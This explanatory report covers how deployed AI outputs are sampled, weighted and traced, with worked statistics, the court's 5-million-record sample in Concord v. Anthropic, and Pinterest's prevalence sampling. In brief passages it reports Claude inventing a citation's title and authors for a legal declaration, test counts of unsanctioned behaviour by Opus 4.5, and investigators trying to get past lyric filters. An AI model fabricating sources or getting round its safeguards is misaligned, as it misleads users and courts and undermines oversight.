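# Sampling and Tracing the Outputs of Deployed AI Systems

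## The basic ideas of sampling and tracing AI outputs

A deployed AI system is one that has been released for ordinary use, such as a chatbot, coding assistant or customer-service agent. It produces text far faster than anyone can read it, so a company, regulator or court that wants to know how it behaves reads some of its outputs and draws conclusions about the rest. Sampling is choosing which outputs to read. Tracing is identifying the conversation each of those outputs came from, the model version that wrote it and the rule used to select it. Statisticians developed much of the theory of sampling in the first half of the twentieth century, for surveys of people and households. Applying it to AI outputs is newer, and practitioners still need more guidance on methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, recorded repeated calls for it when it reviewed the monitoring of AI systems after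 release.

Some published research reports rates about as low as the one in the claim "this assistant gives dangerous advice in 1 of 10,000 replies". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million user conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found signs that a user had acted on the assistant's advice against the user's own values in 0.018% of conversations, a little under 2 in 10,000.

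For a sample to support a claim like this, someone must first define which replies the claim covers. The sample must be drawn from those replies with known probabilities, and it must be large enough for an event this rare. The labels "dangerous" and "not dangerous" must be correct or have a known error rate. Anyone who disputes the figure must be able to trace it to the replies it is based on.

### Population, frame and unit

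The *target population* is all the outputs that a claim is about, for example every reply the assistant sent in October. The *sampling frame* is the list or store from which a reviewer can draw. The two seldom match. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, and it describes its estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic. Statistics Canada states in *Coverage and frames*, a guideline for official surveys, that if practical exclusions make the surveyed population differ from the target population, a probability sample supports valid inference only about the surveyed population.

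*Coverage error* arises when the frame omits items that differ from those it contains. Its size is easy to calculate when the rates are known, but in practice they are not. Suppose the frame holds 80% of October's replies, and 0.5 in every 10,000 of these contain dangerous advice, while the rate among the missing 20% is 3 in 10,000. The rate for the whole month is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who read every reply in the frame would report half that rate. Drawing more items from the same frame would not reduce the error.

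The *sampling unit* is the thing drawn, such as a message, a prompt-output pair, a conversation, or a user. Changing the unit can change a rate several-fold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages but, for the same traffic, among about 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The claim about dangerous advice also depends on the unit. If a user receives 100 replies a week, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, the user has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply that week. If dangerous replies are concentrated in a few people's conversations, fewer users receive one, and those users receive several.

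### Ways of drawing a sample

An item's *inclusion probability* is the chance that the procedure draws it. Its *weight* is the inverse of that chance, which is the number of items in the frame that it represents. If a reviewer draws 100,000 replies at random from 100 million, each reply has an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000 and a weight of 1,000. In a *probability sample*, every item in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal (Statistics Canada, *Probability sampling*).

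In a *simple random sample*, every item has the same chance of being selected, and so does every possible set of items of the chosen size. Drawing one requires only a complete list and a random number generator. *Systematic sampling*, which takes items at a fixed interval (such as every thousandth) from a random starting point, usually works about as well, unless the list has a repeating pattern that matches the interval. For example, if a log has one file per hour, taking every 24th file selects conversations from the same hour each day.

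A *stratified sample* is one that a reviewer draws separately from groups, called strata, such as months, languages or risk levels. Stratifying helps most with small groups. In an example from Statistics Canada, a simple random sample of 25,000 Canadian high school students would include little more than 100 from Prince Edward Island. Similarly, if half a percent of an assistant's replies concern medicines, 10,000 random draws will include about 50 of them. The reviewer can instead draw 5,000 from the medical replies and 5,000 from the rest. In a frame of 100 million, each sampled medical reply then has a weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 19,900. An overall rate that ignored these weights would count the medical replies about 200 times too heavily relative to the others.

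A *clustered* sample is made up of whole groups. For example, a reviewer might draw conversations at random and read every reply in each. This is convenient, and reading the whole conversation is often the only way to understand a reply. But replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 50 replies from one conversation carry less information than 50 replies from 50 different conversations. It is generally better to take many small clusters than a few large ones.

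*Hand-picked* samples have no inclusion probabilities, but they can still be the right tool. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On one such set of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the then-new GPT-5 model had a compliance score of 91%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average traffic, so the 9% failure rate can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users encounter failures.

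### How precise a rate can be

Suppose that a simple random sample of 100,000 October replies contains 10 dangerous ones. The estimated rate, p, is 1 in 10,000. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different count, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a proportion, where n is the number of independent draws:

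SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error here is √(0.0001 × 0.9999 / 100,000), or about 0.000032. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 0.4 to 1.6 in 10,000. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The half-width is 62% of the estimate, a ratio called the relative margin of error. With a million draws and 100 dangerous replies, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. The same formula can be solved for the number of draws needed to reach a chosen precision.

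The formula is unreliable when there are very few hits. With three, for example, the lower limit falls below zero. Sharma and colleagues used a variant that avoids this problem, the Wilson score method, and reported an interval of 0.016% to 0.021% around their 0.018%. The plain formula gives almost the same interval, 0.016% to 0.020%, because there were some 270 hits.

Clustering matters much more. The formula assumes independent draws, but replies from the same conversation are not independent. Miller recomputed the standard errors of three language-model tests whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The correct standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. Because precision grows only with the square root of n, an analyst whose standard error is three times too small has overestimated the information in the sample about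 ninefold.

The discussion so far covers only sampling error, which arises from chance in which items are drawn. Mosteller and Elashoff, in *Errors*, mention an old complaint that statisticians study sampling error so closely that they neglect other kinds, which are frequently more important. For the Claude figure, for example, a smaller model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant or in which the user showed malicious intent. In a validation test, this screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe warning sign. If it also lost a tenth of the cases in which users acted against their values, the true rate would be about 0.020% rather than 0.018%, a shift about as large as the published margin of error. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a probable lower bound, since people who regret following the advice may never tell the assistant.

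### When the sample contains no cases

A reviewer who reads 1,000 replies and finds none dangerous can't rule out, at the 95% level, a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean draws in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. Using 3/n as the upper limit when no events have been seen is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

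So 1,000 clean replies rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, and it takes 30,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. Even a failure that rare can happen often in deployment. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, a failure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would happen 10,000 times a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for finding rare behaviours in language models, starts from the observation that a deployed model answers more requests, and more varied ones, than it did in testing, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the tests can still occur after release.

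The bound 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose ample evidence shows that an old feature fails in 1 of 200 uses, and a new one has run 300 times without failure. The upper bound on the new feature's failure rate is 1 in 100. A manager who compares that bound with the old rate will keep the old feature, though there is no evidence against the new one yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection in general terms and recommends that analysts combine the data with what they already know about the likely rate, then work with the whole range of plausible values. This advice is sound where such knowledge exists, but there may be little of it for a new model version, and 3/n can be calculated without guessing the likely rate.

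The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognises every dangerous reply in the sample. If the labelling method misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms distort the estimate even more when the event is rare. Many reviewers now use a *judge model*, a language model that labels sampled outputs. If a million replies include 100 dangerous ones, a judge that flags 90% of the dangerous replies and 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The total is about eleven times the true number of dangerous replies. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Reviewers can correct the count by checking the flagged replies, provided they can find them again.

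### What "representative" means

People usually defend a sample by calling it representative. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found the word ambiguous and wrote four papers about it, the first of which appeared in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews the six uses that the early papers identified. They apply to a sample of chatbot replies as follows.

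| Use of the word | What it would mean for a sample of chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported praise | The replies are "representative", with no account of how anyone chose them |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing about a reply made it likelier to enter the sample |
| Miniature of the population | Languages, topics and model versions appear in the same proportions as in the full traffic |
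| Typical or ideal case | Each reply is an ordinary example of its kind |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of request appears at least once, in any proportion |
| Pointer to a method | The word stands for a sampling procedure that the text specifies later |

The first use still occurs: Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found it in the documentation of a dataset from a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. Coverage is a good aim for finding out what kinds of failure exist, but a sample built for coverage will overstate rare kinds of request and cannot by itself show how often failures occur. Most people picture a representative sample as a miniature of the population, but no sample can fully achieve this. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, observe that it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination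 of variables, including those that nobody has measured.

For the claim of 1 in 10,000, the relevant meaning of "representative" is the absence of selective forces, because that meaning lets a reviewer calculate the error. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman found it hard to define a representative sample, so in 1934 he defined a representative *method* instead, one that gives sound estimates on average and a measure of their precision. On that view, a deliberately lopsided sample is acceptable as long as the inclusion probabilities are known. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) disagrees, arguing that representativeness is a property of a sample with respect to a particular dimension, not of a technique. A small random sample may match the population badly on that dimension, and a non-random one may happen to match it well. The two positions are compatible, because random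 selection guarantees something about the long run of samples, while the reviewer has only one. Chasalow and Levy quote a 1939 remark that the long run offers little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

### The usual checks

Reviewers therefore test the particular sample they have drawn, most simply by comparing it with known totals. If server counts show that 30% of the replies in the frame were in Spanish, a simple random sample of 10,000 should contain about 3,000 Spanish replies, give or take 90. A count of 2,700 points to a fault in the extraction, perhaps a text filter that drops accented characters. Reviewers can check the frame in the same way. Statistics Canada advises survey managers to match frames against other sources, look for duplicates and check that counts agree. The number of replies in an AI provider's log, for example, should equal the number recorded by its billing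 system.

Comparing the items that were included with those that were not is a harder and more revealing test. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) makes this comparison for a 1998 Dutch household survey, using registers that also covered the people who had not responded. After one month, 47.2% of the sample had responded, and 10.5% of those respondents received a social allowance, compared with 12.1% of the full sample. After a second month, the response rate was 59.7%, and the share receiving an allowance was 10.4%. The share with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, when the correct value was 15.0%. The extra responses made the estimates slightly less accurate because the late respondents were even less like the full sample than the early ones. The figures imply that only about 10% of the late respondents received an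 allowance and about 11% had a parent born abroad.

Schouten and colleagues condense such comparisons into one number, the R-indicator. Each unit has some probability ρ of responding, S(ρ) is the standard deviation of those probabilities across units, and

R = 1 − 2S(ρ)

An R of 1 means that everyone was equally likely to respond. The measure also works for AI logs if ρ is the probability that a reply survives into the frame. If half of all replies survive with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2 and R is 0.6. R can be misleadingly high when the frame is very small. If only 1% of replies survive on average, the probabilities have little room to vary, so R cannot fall below 0.8, however selective the process was. R also does not reflect differences on a variable that nobody recorded for the missing items. For example, a provider may know the language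 and length of a chat whose text it has deleted, but not whether the advice in it was dangerous.

The third check is to draw a second sample of the same size from the same frame, using fresh random numbers, and test whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the first 100,000 replies contained 10 dangerous ones and the second 100,000 contain 17. The standard error of the difference is about √(10 + 17), or 5.2, so a gap of 7 is consistent with chance, and combining the two samples gives a better estimate, 1.35 in 10,000. The reviewer has to report both draws, because redrawing until a preferred result appears reintroduces selection. Redrawing also does not reduce coverage error, since both samples lack whatever the frame lacks.

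### What makes an item traceable

*Traceability* is the ability to go from a sampled item or a published figure back to the original output and its context. It depends on what the reviewer stored with the text. Here is an invented record for one of the 10 replies labeled "dangerous" in the October sample of 100,000, drawn from a frame of 100 million.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | 7f3a-0219 |
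| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:32 UTC |
| Model version | assistant-4.1 |
| Preceding context | Six messages; the user, a veterinary nurse, pastes a prescription that allows a second dose for a dog |
| Reply | "Yes, you can double the dose tonight." |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 1,000 (weight 1,000) |
| Labels | Judge model, from the reply alone: dangerous. Human reviewer, from the whole conversation: not dangerous |

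The *item identifier* is a code that stays attached to one output through storage, sampling, labelling and review. The text can't identify an output, because an assistant sends the reply "Yes." many times a day. The time and model version show whether the reply belongs to the population the claim covers and whether the system that produced it is still in service. When a reply depends on several software steps, such as a search or a database query, engineers also store trace and span identifiers that link the steps. The inclusion probability has to be recorded when the sample is drawn, because nobody can recover it from the text afterwards. Labels need a note of who or what assigned them and under which definition. OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its own definitions and tools change.

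The context in this record contradicts the first label. If the human reviewer is right, the sample contains 9 dangerous replies and the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.9 in 10,000.

If the record lost its identifier, time, version and six messages, and kept only the reply, its weight and the judge's label, the sample would be as representative as before, because chance picked the reply and the weight is intact. But nobody could find the error in the label, and an engineer who wanted to correct the behaviour would not know which model to look at. If the record instead kept every field except the inclusion probability, and had reached the reviewer through a customer's complaint, anyone with access could confirm what the assistant wrote, when, and in reply to what, but even a thousand such records would not show how often the behaviour occurs.

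The study of Claude conversations uses a random sample, but it prints no raw conversations, to protect users, so outside readers cannot trace its percentages to individual cases. *Propensity Inference* (2026) placed models in artificial test environments, counted unsanctioned behaviour and released all the transcripts. It found 532 cases in 8,307 runs of Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, or 6%, and readers can look up every case. All 532 come from the two environments with the most runs, out of eleven. If each environment counted equally, the average would be under 2%. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the runs come from the researchers' tests.

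Storing context reduces users' privacy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on detecting psychological risk factors in chats, proposes that developers validate their classifiers on synthetic and outside data, so that staff need not routinely read the private conversations a classifier flags. It also cautions that a classifier's probability estimates may not hold for real traffic. A developer will struggle to check whether they do without reading some of that traffic. *De-identification*, the removal or masking of details that could reveal who a user is, only partly resolves the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping useful context. Masking the words "veterinary nurse" and the prescription in the record above would make the reply look dangerous again.

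## How many Claude records a court ordered in the song lyrics case

In 2025, in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California had to decide how large a sample of Claude's outputs should be. Concord, Universal Music Group, ABKCO and related music publishers had sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023. They allege that Anthropic copied the lyrics of about 500 songs to train Claude, and that Claude reproduces those lyrics for users. Part of the dispute concerns how often people ask Claude for lyrics and how often they get them. The evidence was in Anthropic's stored prompts and outputs from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024.

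In its *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that searching the whole log raised problems of burden and technical feasibility. On 25 March 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen therefore ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" that included records from before and after the suit and kept every output with its prompt. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months. She left the sample size for the parties to agree on, but they failed to reach an agreement.

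Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, questioned the judge's use of "significant". Statistical significance describes the result of a test, such as whether a difference is likely to be more than chance, and does not normally describe a set of data. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, took the court to mean a "representative" sample, one large enough to estimate accurately how common lyric requests were among "hundreds of millions" of records. But even a very large sample can be unrepresentative if it comes from the wrong days. The parties then argued about both the number of records and the days they should come from.

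### From a margin of error to a number of records

A margin of error of 0.003 percentage points sounds tiny, but it is half of a rate of 0.006%. For rare events, analysts therefore often use the relative margin of error, E. If Z is the number of standard errors in the half-width (1.96 for 95% confidence), then

E = Z√( p(1 − p) / n ) / p = Z√( (1 − p) / (pn) )

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula in Chen's declaration:

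n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

Here p is the rate the analyst expects to find. With p = 0.0001 (100 per million) and E = 0.25, n is 3.8416 × 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.0625), or 614,595 records.

When the event is rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so the relative margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of pn, the number of events the sample should contain. At 60 lyric requests per million records, a sample of 5 million records should contain about 300 requests, which gives a relative margin of about 1.96/√300, or 11.3%. Halving the margin requires four times as many events, and so four times as many records.

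The table applies the formula to the figures that the parties and the court used.

| Calculation | Assumed rate per million | Relative margin | Records needed | Expected lyric requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main figure | 100 | 25% | 614,595 | 61 |
| Anthropic, tighter margin | 100 | 20% | 960,304 | 96 |
| Anthropic, lower rate | 60 | 25% | 1,024,365 | 61 |
| Publishers | 60 | 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 |
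| Court | 60 | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |

Anthropic proposed 1 million records. The publishers asked for 24.5 million in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). That is about 4% fewer than the formula gives, and a standard correction for finite populations may explain the gap. The correction divides the formula's result, n, by 1 + n/N, where N is the number of records in the log. N is under seal, but the correction would give 24.5 million if N were around 570 million.

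Apart from that correction, the size of the log doesn't affect the answer. Anthropic used this point to rebut the objection that 1 million was too small a fraction of the whole. It cited two earlier cases in which courts had approved samples of about 2,000, which were 5% of a population of 43,000 in one case and 15% of a population of 13,000 in the other.

### How the court chose 5 million

The publishers accepted Anthropic's assumed rate of 60 per million for the purpose of the calculation, and both sides wanted 95% confidence, but they disagreed about the margin of error. The publishers said 5% was common practice and 25% was the outer limit of what is acceptable. Anthropic replied that statisticians widely accept 25% for rare events, and Chen added that unnecessarily large samples are an unethical waste of resources.

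The parties' experts disagreed less than the filings suggest. According to the court's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the publishers' expert, Buchan, testified that margins from 5% to 25% were workable, and Chen gave a range of 10% to 50%. Both therefore accepted margins from 10% to 25%, which correspond to 6.4 million records at 10% and 1 million at 25%. On 23 May 2025 the judge chose a margin of about 11.3% and ordered 5 million prompt-output pairs, a number that came up again in a New York dispute over ChatGPT conversations. The judge may well have started from the number of records, since 5 million is round and 11.3% is not. The statistical evidence left a range of sample sizes, and the judge chose within it by weighing the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case.

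To support the 25% margin, Chen's declaration cited an article that did not exist. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation, and Claude had invented a title and authors, though the link led to a real article. A manual check missed the error. The judge struck the paragraph containing the citation and counted the error against the declaration's credibility. The real article gives a range of 10% to 50%, according to Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), so it offers little support for 25% as a settled standard.

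### If the assumed rate is wrong

Nobody had measured the rate of 60 per million. Chen had no pilot sample and relied on a manual review of some of the records, done while the parties negotiated search terms. That review suggested that lyric requests were very rare.

A wrong guess for p changes the precision of the result but does not bias it. The guess is used only to choose n, and the analyst calculates the rate and its interval from the number of lyric requests counted in the records. If the true rate were 10 per million, 5 million records would contain about 50 requests and the margin would be 28%. If it were 600 per million, they would contain about 3,000 and the margin would be under 4%.

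Rarer events require larger samples, so each side's claim about how often users asked for lyrics weakened its position on sample size. Anthropic maintained that such requests were exceptional, which implied a need for more records than it wanted to produce. It also pointed out that the publishers' allegation that "countless users" asked for lyrics suggested a smaller sample than they were requesting.

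The publishers' better argument was that no single rate fits all the questions in the case. Requests for existing lyrics, requests for new songs and failures of Claude's filters occur at different rates, and the figure can vary greatly depending on which event is counted. If the log held fewer than a billion records, a rate of 60 per million means fewer than 60,000 lyric requests in six months. Yet the publishers allege that "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records in nine days of September 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026). That keyword count would include people who wanted help with their own songs.

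Even the publishers' 24.5 million records would have been a poor way to find the rarest events, such as their example of an Anthropic founder using Claude to look up lyrics. In a log of 500 million records, any one record has a 1% chance of entering a sample of 5 million and about a 5% chance of entering one of 24.5 million. A lawyer who wants the founder's record would do better to search for it by name or account. If a kind of event never appears in the sample of 5 million, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per million, so the full log could still contain about 300 cases.

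### Chosen days or random draws

The publishers proposed taking records from a fixed set of calendar days before and after the complaint. Anthropic proposed drawing records at random from the whole six months, with every record equally likely to be chosen.

At the March 2025 hearing, the publishers asked for data from both before and after Anthropic introduced guardrails, the filters meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, as Law360's *Music Publishers, Anthropic Fight Over Song Lyric Discovery* reported. Days on either side of the complaint would supply plenty of records from before and after Anthropic knew of the suit. With whole days, a reviewer can also check that nothing is missing by comparing the number of records with the server's total for the day.

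Chen's objections were mostly sound. People use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends. The number of users was growing fast, and product updates or marketing campaigns could have changed what they asked for. Days close to the filing might also contain unusual activity, including tests by the publishers' agents. Using fixed days also gives records from all other days no chance of being sampled. Choosing the days at random would have solved that problem, but the sample would still have been clustered, so estimates from its 24.5 million records would be less precise than estimates from the same number of records sampled individually.

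However, Chen overstated the benefit of a sample of 1 million in writing that it would "neutralize" differences in language, location and time of day. Random selection keeps those differences from biasing the overall rate at any sample size, but a million records would contain about 60 lyric requests, too few to compare several languages.

The judge adopted random selection but kept the publishers' division of the records into two periods. Anthropic had to draw 2.5 million pairs from 22 September to 18 October 2023 and another 2.5 million from 19 October 2023 to 22 March 2024.

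### Two halves from unequal periods

The first period supplied half of the sample, although it lasted 27 days and the second lasted 156. If traffic had been the same every day, the first period would hold about 15% of the records. It probably held less, because the user base was growing.

The equal split is useful for comparing the two periods. Suppose the first period held 15% of the log and lyric requests occurred at a rate of 60 per million records in both periods. A simple random sample of 5 million would include 750,000 records from the first period, with about 45 lyric requests and a relative margin of 29%. The court's design gives 2.5 million records from that period, with 150 requests and a margin of 16%. Pinterest's method for finding harmful content goes further by oversampling individual items according to their predicted risk.

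For any figure about the six months as a whole, though, the analyst has to weight the records. Take an invented log of 500 million records, with 75 million in the first period and 425 million in the second, and suppose the sample shows these rates:

| | Before the suit | After the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 75 million | 425 million |
| Records in the sample | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
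| Weight of each sampled record | 30 | 170 |
| Lyric requests in the sample | 250 | 125 |
| Rate per million | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated requests in the log | 7,500 | 21,250 |

Pooling the sample gives 375 requests in 5 million records, or 75 per million. Weighting each period's rate by its share of the log gives 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 50 = 57.5 per million, or 28,750 requests in all 500 million records. The pooled figure is 30% too high, and a sample ten times as large with the same equal split would be just as far off.

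Weighting also reduces precision. The court's 11.3% is the margin for a simple random sample of 5 million. With the split that the judge ordered, a first period holding 15% of the log, and equal rates in both periods, the margin for the whole six months is 13.8%, about what a simple random sample of 3.4 million would give. This margin is still well inside the range both experts had accepted.

The order does not mention weights. Anthropic can calculate them from its record counts, but outsiders cannot while the counts are under seal. Anthropic may not dispute in court that the sample is representative, but the unweighted total still gives the first period too much influence.

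### Prompts that investigators chose

The publishers also had evidence from their own investigators. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on their direct requests for lyrics, which Claude answered with exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs then in the suit. This is much stronger evidence that Claude can reproduce these songs than the random sample is, because about 300 lyric requests, spread over all the songs users might ask about, could not cover 499 particular ones. The publishers also argue that delivering a copy to a plaintiff's investigator is enough to establish infringement. If so, this part of their claim does not depend on how often such copies appear in Claude's outputs.

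The investigators' prompts cannot show how often ordinary users receive lyrics, because the investigators were looking for them. The prompts also do not show how easily Claude can be made to produce lyrics. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over about 4,659 records of prompts and outputs, all of which they relied on. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successes might have taken hundreds of failed attempts. The success rate would be 100% if each of the 499 songs took one prompt, but only 2% if each took 50. The judge refused, finding the request overbroad because the undisclosed prompts were protected legal work.

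The issue came up again when the publishers planned to use their investigators' results to show that Claude's guardrails did not work. On 12 October 2025 the judge ruled that fairness required letting Anthropic learn how often the guardrails had worked. The publishers had to disclose how many of the 5 million pairs in the sample came from them or their agents, how many of those prompts produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. The judge did not make them reveal their investigators' account names, which could have exposed the prompts.

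Concord Music Group and Anthropic then disagreed about a third set of records, according to their *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order*. Anthropic had searched the six months of records for titles and lyrics of the songs in the suit and produced the roughly 15,000 pairs that matched. It wanted the same three counts for these pairs so that it would know the "denominator" behind any successes. The publishers answered that the set was not a sample "in any sense", that figures from it would mislead, and that with so few records Anthropic might work out which prompts were theirs. They intended to use only other people's records from the set.

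The publishers were right that nobody can extrapolate from the 15,000. The search matched lyrics as well as song titles, so a reply that reproduced a song could match through its own text, while a refusal had fewer ways to match. The set therefore probably overstates how often attempts to get lyrics succeeded. But the counts could have shown how many of the successes in the set came from investigators. In December 2025 Anthropic was again asking for the investigators' prompts and outputs (Atkins, 2025, *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data*).

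The court had already decided in March 2025 how users would be identified. Anthropic had to give the account names of its own staff and of any publishers' accounts it knew about. It could replace all other names with pseudonyms if it kept them linked to the prompts and kept a key for reversing them. A reviewer can therefore see whether ten lyric requests in the sample came from ten people or from one, without learning who they are. The reviewer might not see the conversation around a request, because the court ordered prompt-output pairs and did not require earlier messages. If a user asks for a song and then types "continue", the second pair may contain lyrics without the request that led to them.

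### What the sample showed

Anthropic used the sample in its request for judgment without a trial, filed in April 2026. Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's analysis, the publishers or their agents made more than 83% of the requests that led Claude to reproduce lyrics from the songs in the suit, and often tried to get around its filters. The figure supports Anthropic's argument, summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), that users, rather than the company, cause any lyric outputs.

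The percentage gives the publishers' side's share of the reproductions but not the total number. If 25 of 30 came from the publishers' side, the 95% Wilson interval for the share is 66% to 93%. If 250 of 300 did, the interval is 79% to 87%. The percentage also covers only the songs in the suit, and it implies that up to 17% of the reproductions went to other people.

Weighting could matter even more. The court's design oversampled the four weeks before the complaint, when the investigators were presumably preparing it. Suppose the sample contained 100 reproductions, with 83 from investigators, all before the suit, and 17 from other users, 7 before it and 10 after. With the invented log's weights of 30 before the suit and 170 after, the investigators account for 2,490 of an estimated 4,400 reproductions, or 57%. If most of their prompts came after the suit, weighting would raise their share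 instead. Infobae's report gives neither the counts nor the weighting, so the 83% is best read as describing the sample until Anthropic's method is public.

The publishers emphasise a different kind of output, newly generated or "synthetic" lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for such lyrics in six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* reported the count without explaining it. Even in a log of 900 million records, that would be 133 per million, more than twice the rate the parties had assumed for lyric requests in 2025.

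The main question before District Judge Eumi Lee is whether copying the lyrics was fair use, an exception to copyright. Lee did not rule on 21 October, but appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a further hearing on 30 October the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Atkins (2026), *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's litigation tracker, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, lists the opinion in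 the case with the 5 million records as still to come.

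## Sampling rare harmful content at Pinterest

Pinterest is an image-sharing platform whose recommendation system chooses which posts, called Pins, each user sees. Every view is one output of that system, and there are billions a day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, February 2026) describes how Pinterest staff estimate how many of those views show content that breaks a given policy. The staff report that the method had run daily for over a year. Pinterest oversamples individual Pins that look risky, so every Pin has its own weight, whereas the court in the lyrics case had only two weights because it oversampled one period.

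Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, which would be cheaper to count. Many people who see harmful content don't report it, and some of them were looking for it.

For one day and one policy, let C be the number of views a Pin received, and let Y be 1 if the Pin violates the policy and 0 if it does not. The prevalence is

θ = Σ C·Y / Σ C

where both sums run over all Pins with at least one view that day. A violating Pin that 10,000 people saw counts 10,000 times, and one that nobody saw does not count. The sampling unit is therefore the Pin, although the result is a share of views. (The share of users who saw a violation is a different figure, which the system does not estimate.)

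### Drawing the daily sample

Each Pin first receives a sampling weight, w:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. Among Pins with 1,000 views, one with a score of 0.8 then has a weight of about 800 and one with a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 10, so the first is about 80 times as likely to enter the sample. New Pins without a score receive the day's median score. The small constant ε keeps every weight above zero, so even a Pin with a risk score of zero can enter the sample.

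Tens of millions of Pins may receive a view in a day. To draw from them in a single pass, Pinterest uses a *weighted reservoir*. The program gives each Pin a random number U between 0 and 1, computes a key, −ln(U)/w, and keeps the m Pins with the smallest keys. If U is 0.5 for both Pins above, their keys are 0.0009 and 0.069. The program also stores the largest key it kept, τ, from which an analyst can later approximate each Pin's inclusion probability:

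π ≈ 1 − exp(−wτ)

If τ is 0.00001, the two probabilities are about 0.8% and 0.01%. *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (2015) instead uses the smallest key left out of the sample, which makes the estimate of a total exactly unbiased. With samples of 10,000 or more, the choice hardly matters.

A simpler method would toss a weighted coin for each Pin, but the number of Pins drawn would vary from day to day. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) prove in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that in large samples a fixed-size version of that method is never less precise, and it can be much more precise. The reservoir also has a fixed size, which suits a fixed labelling budget.

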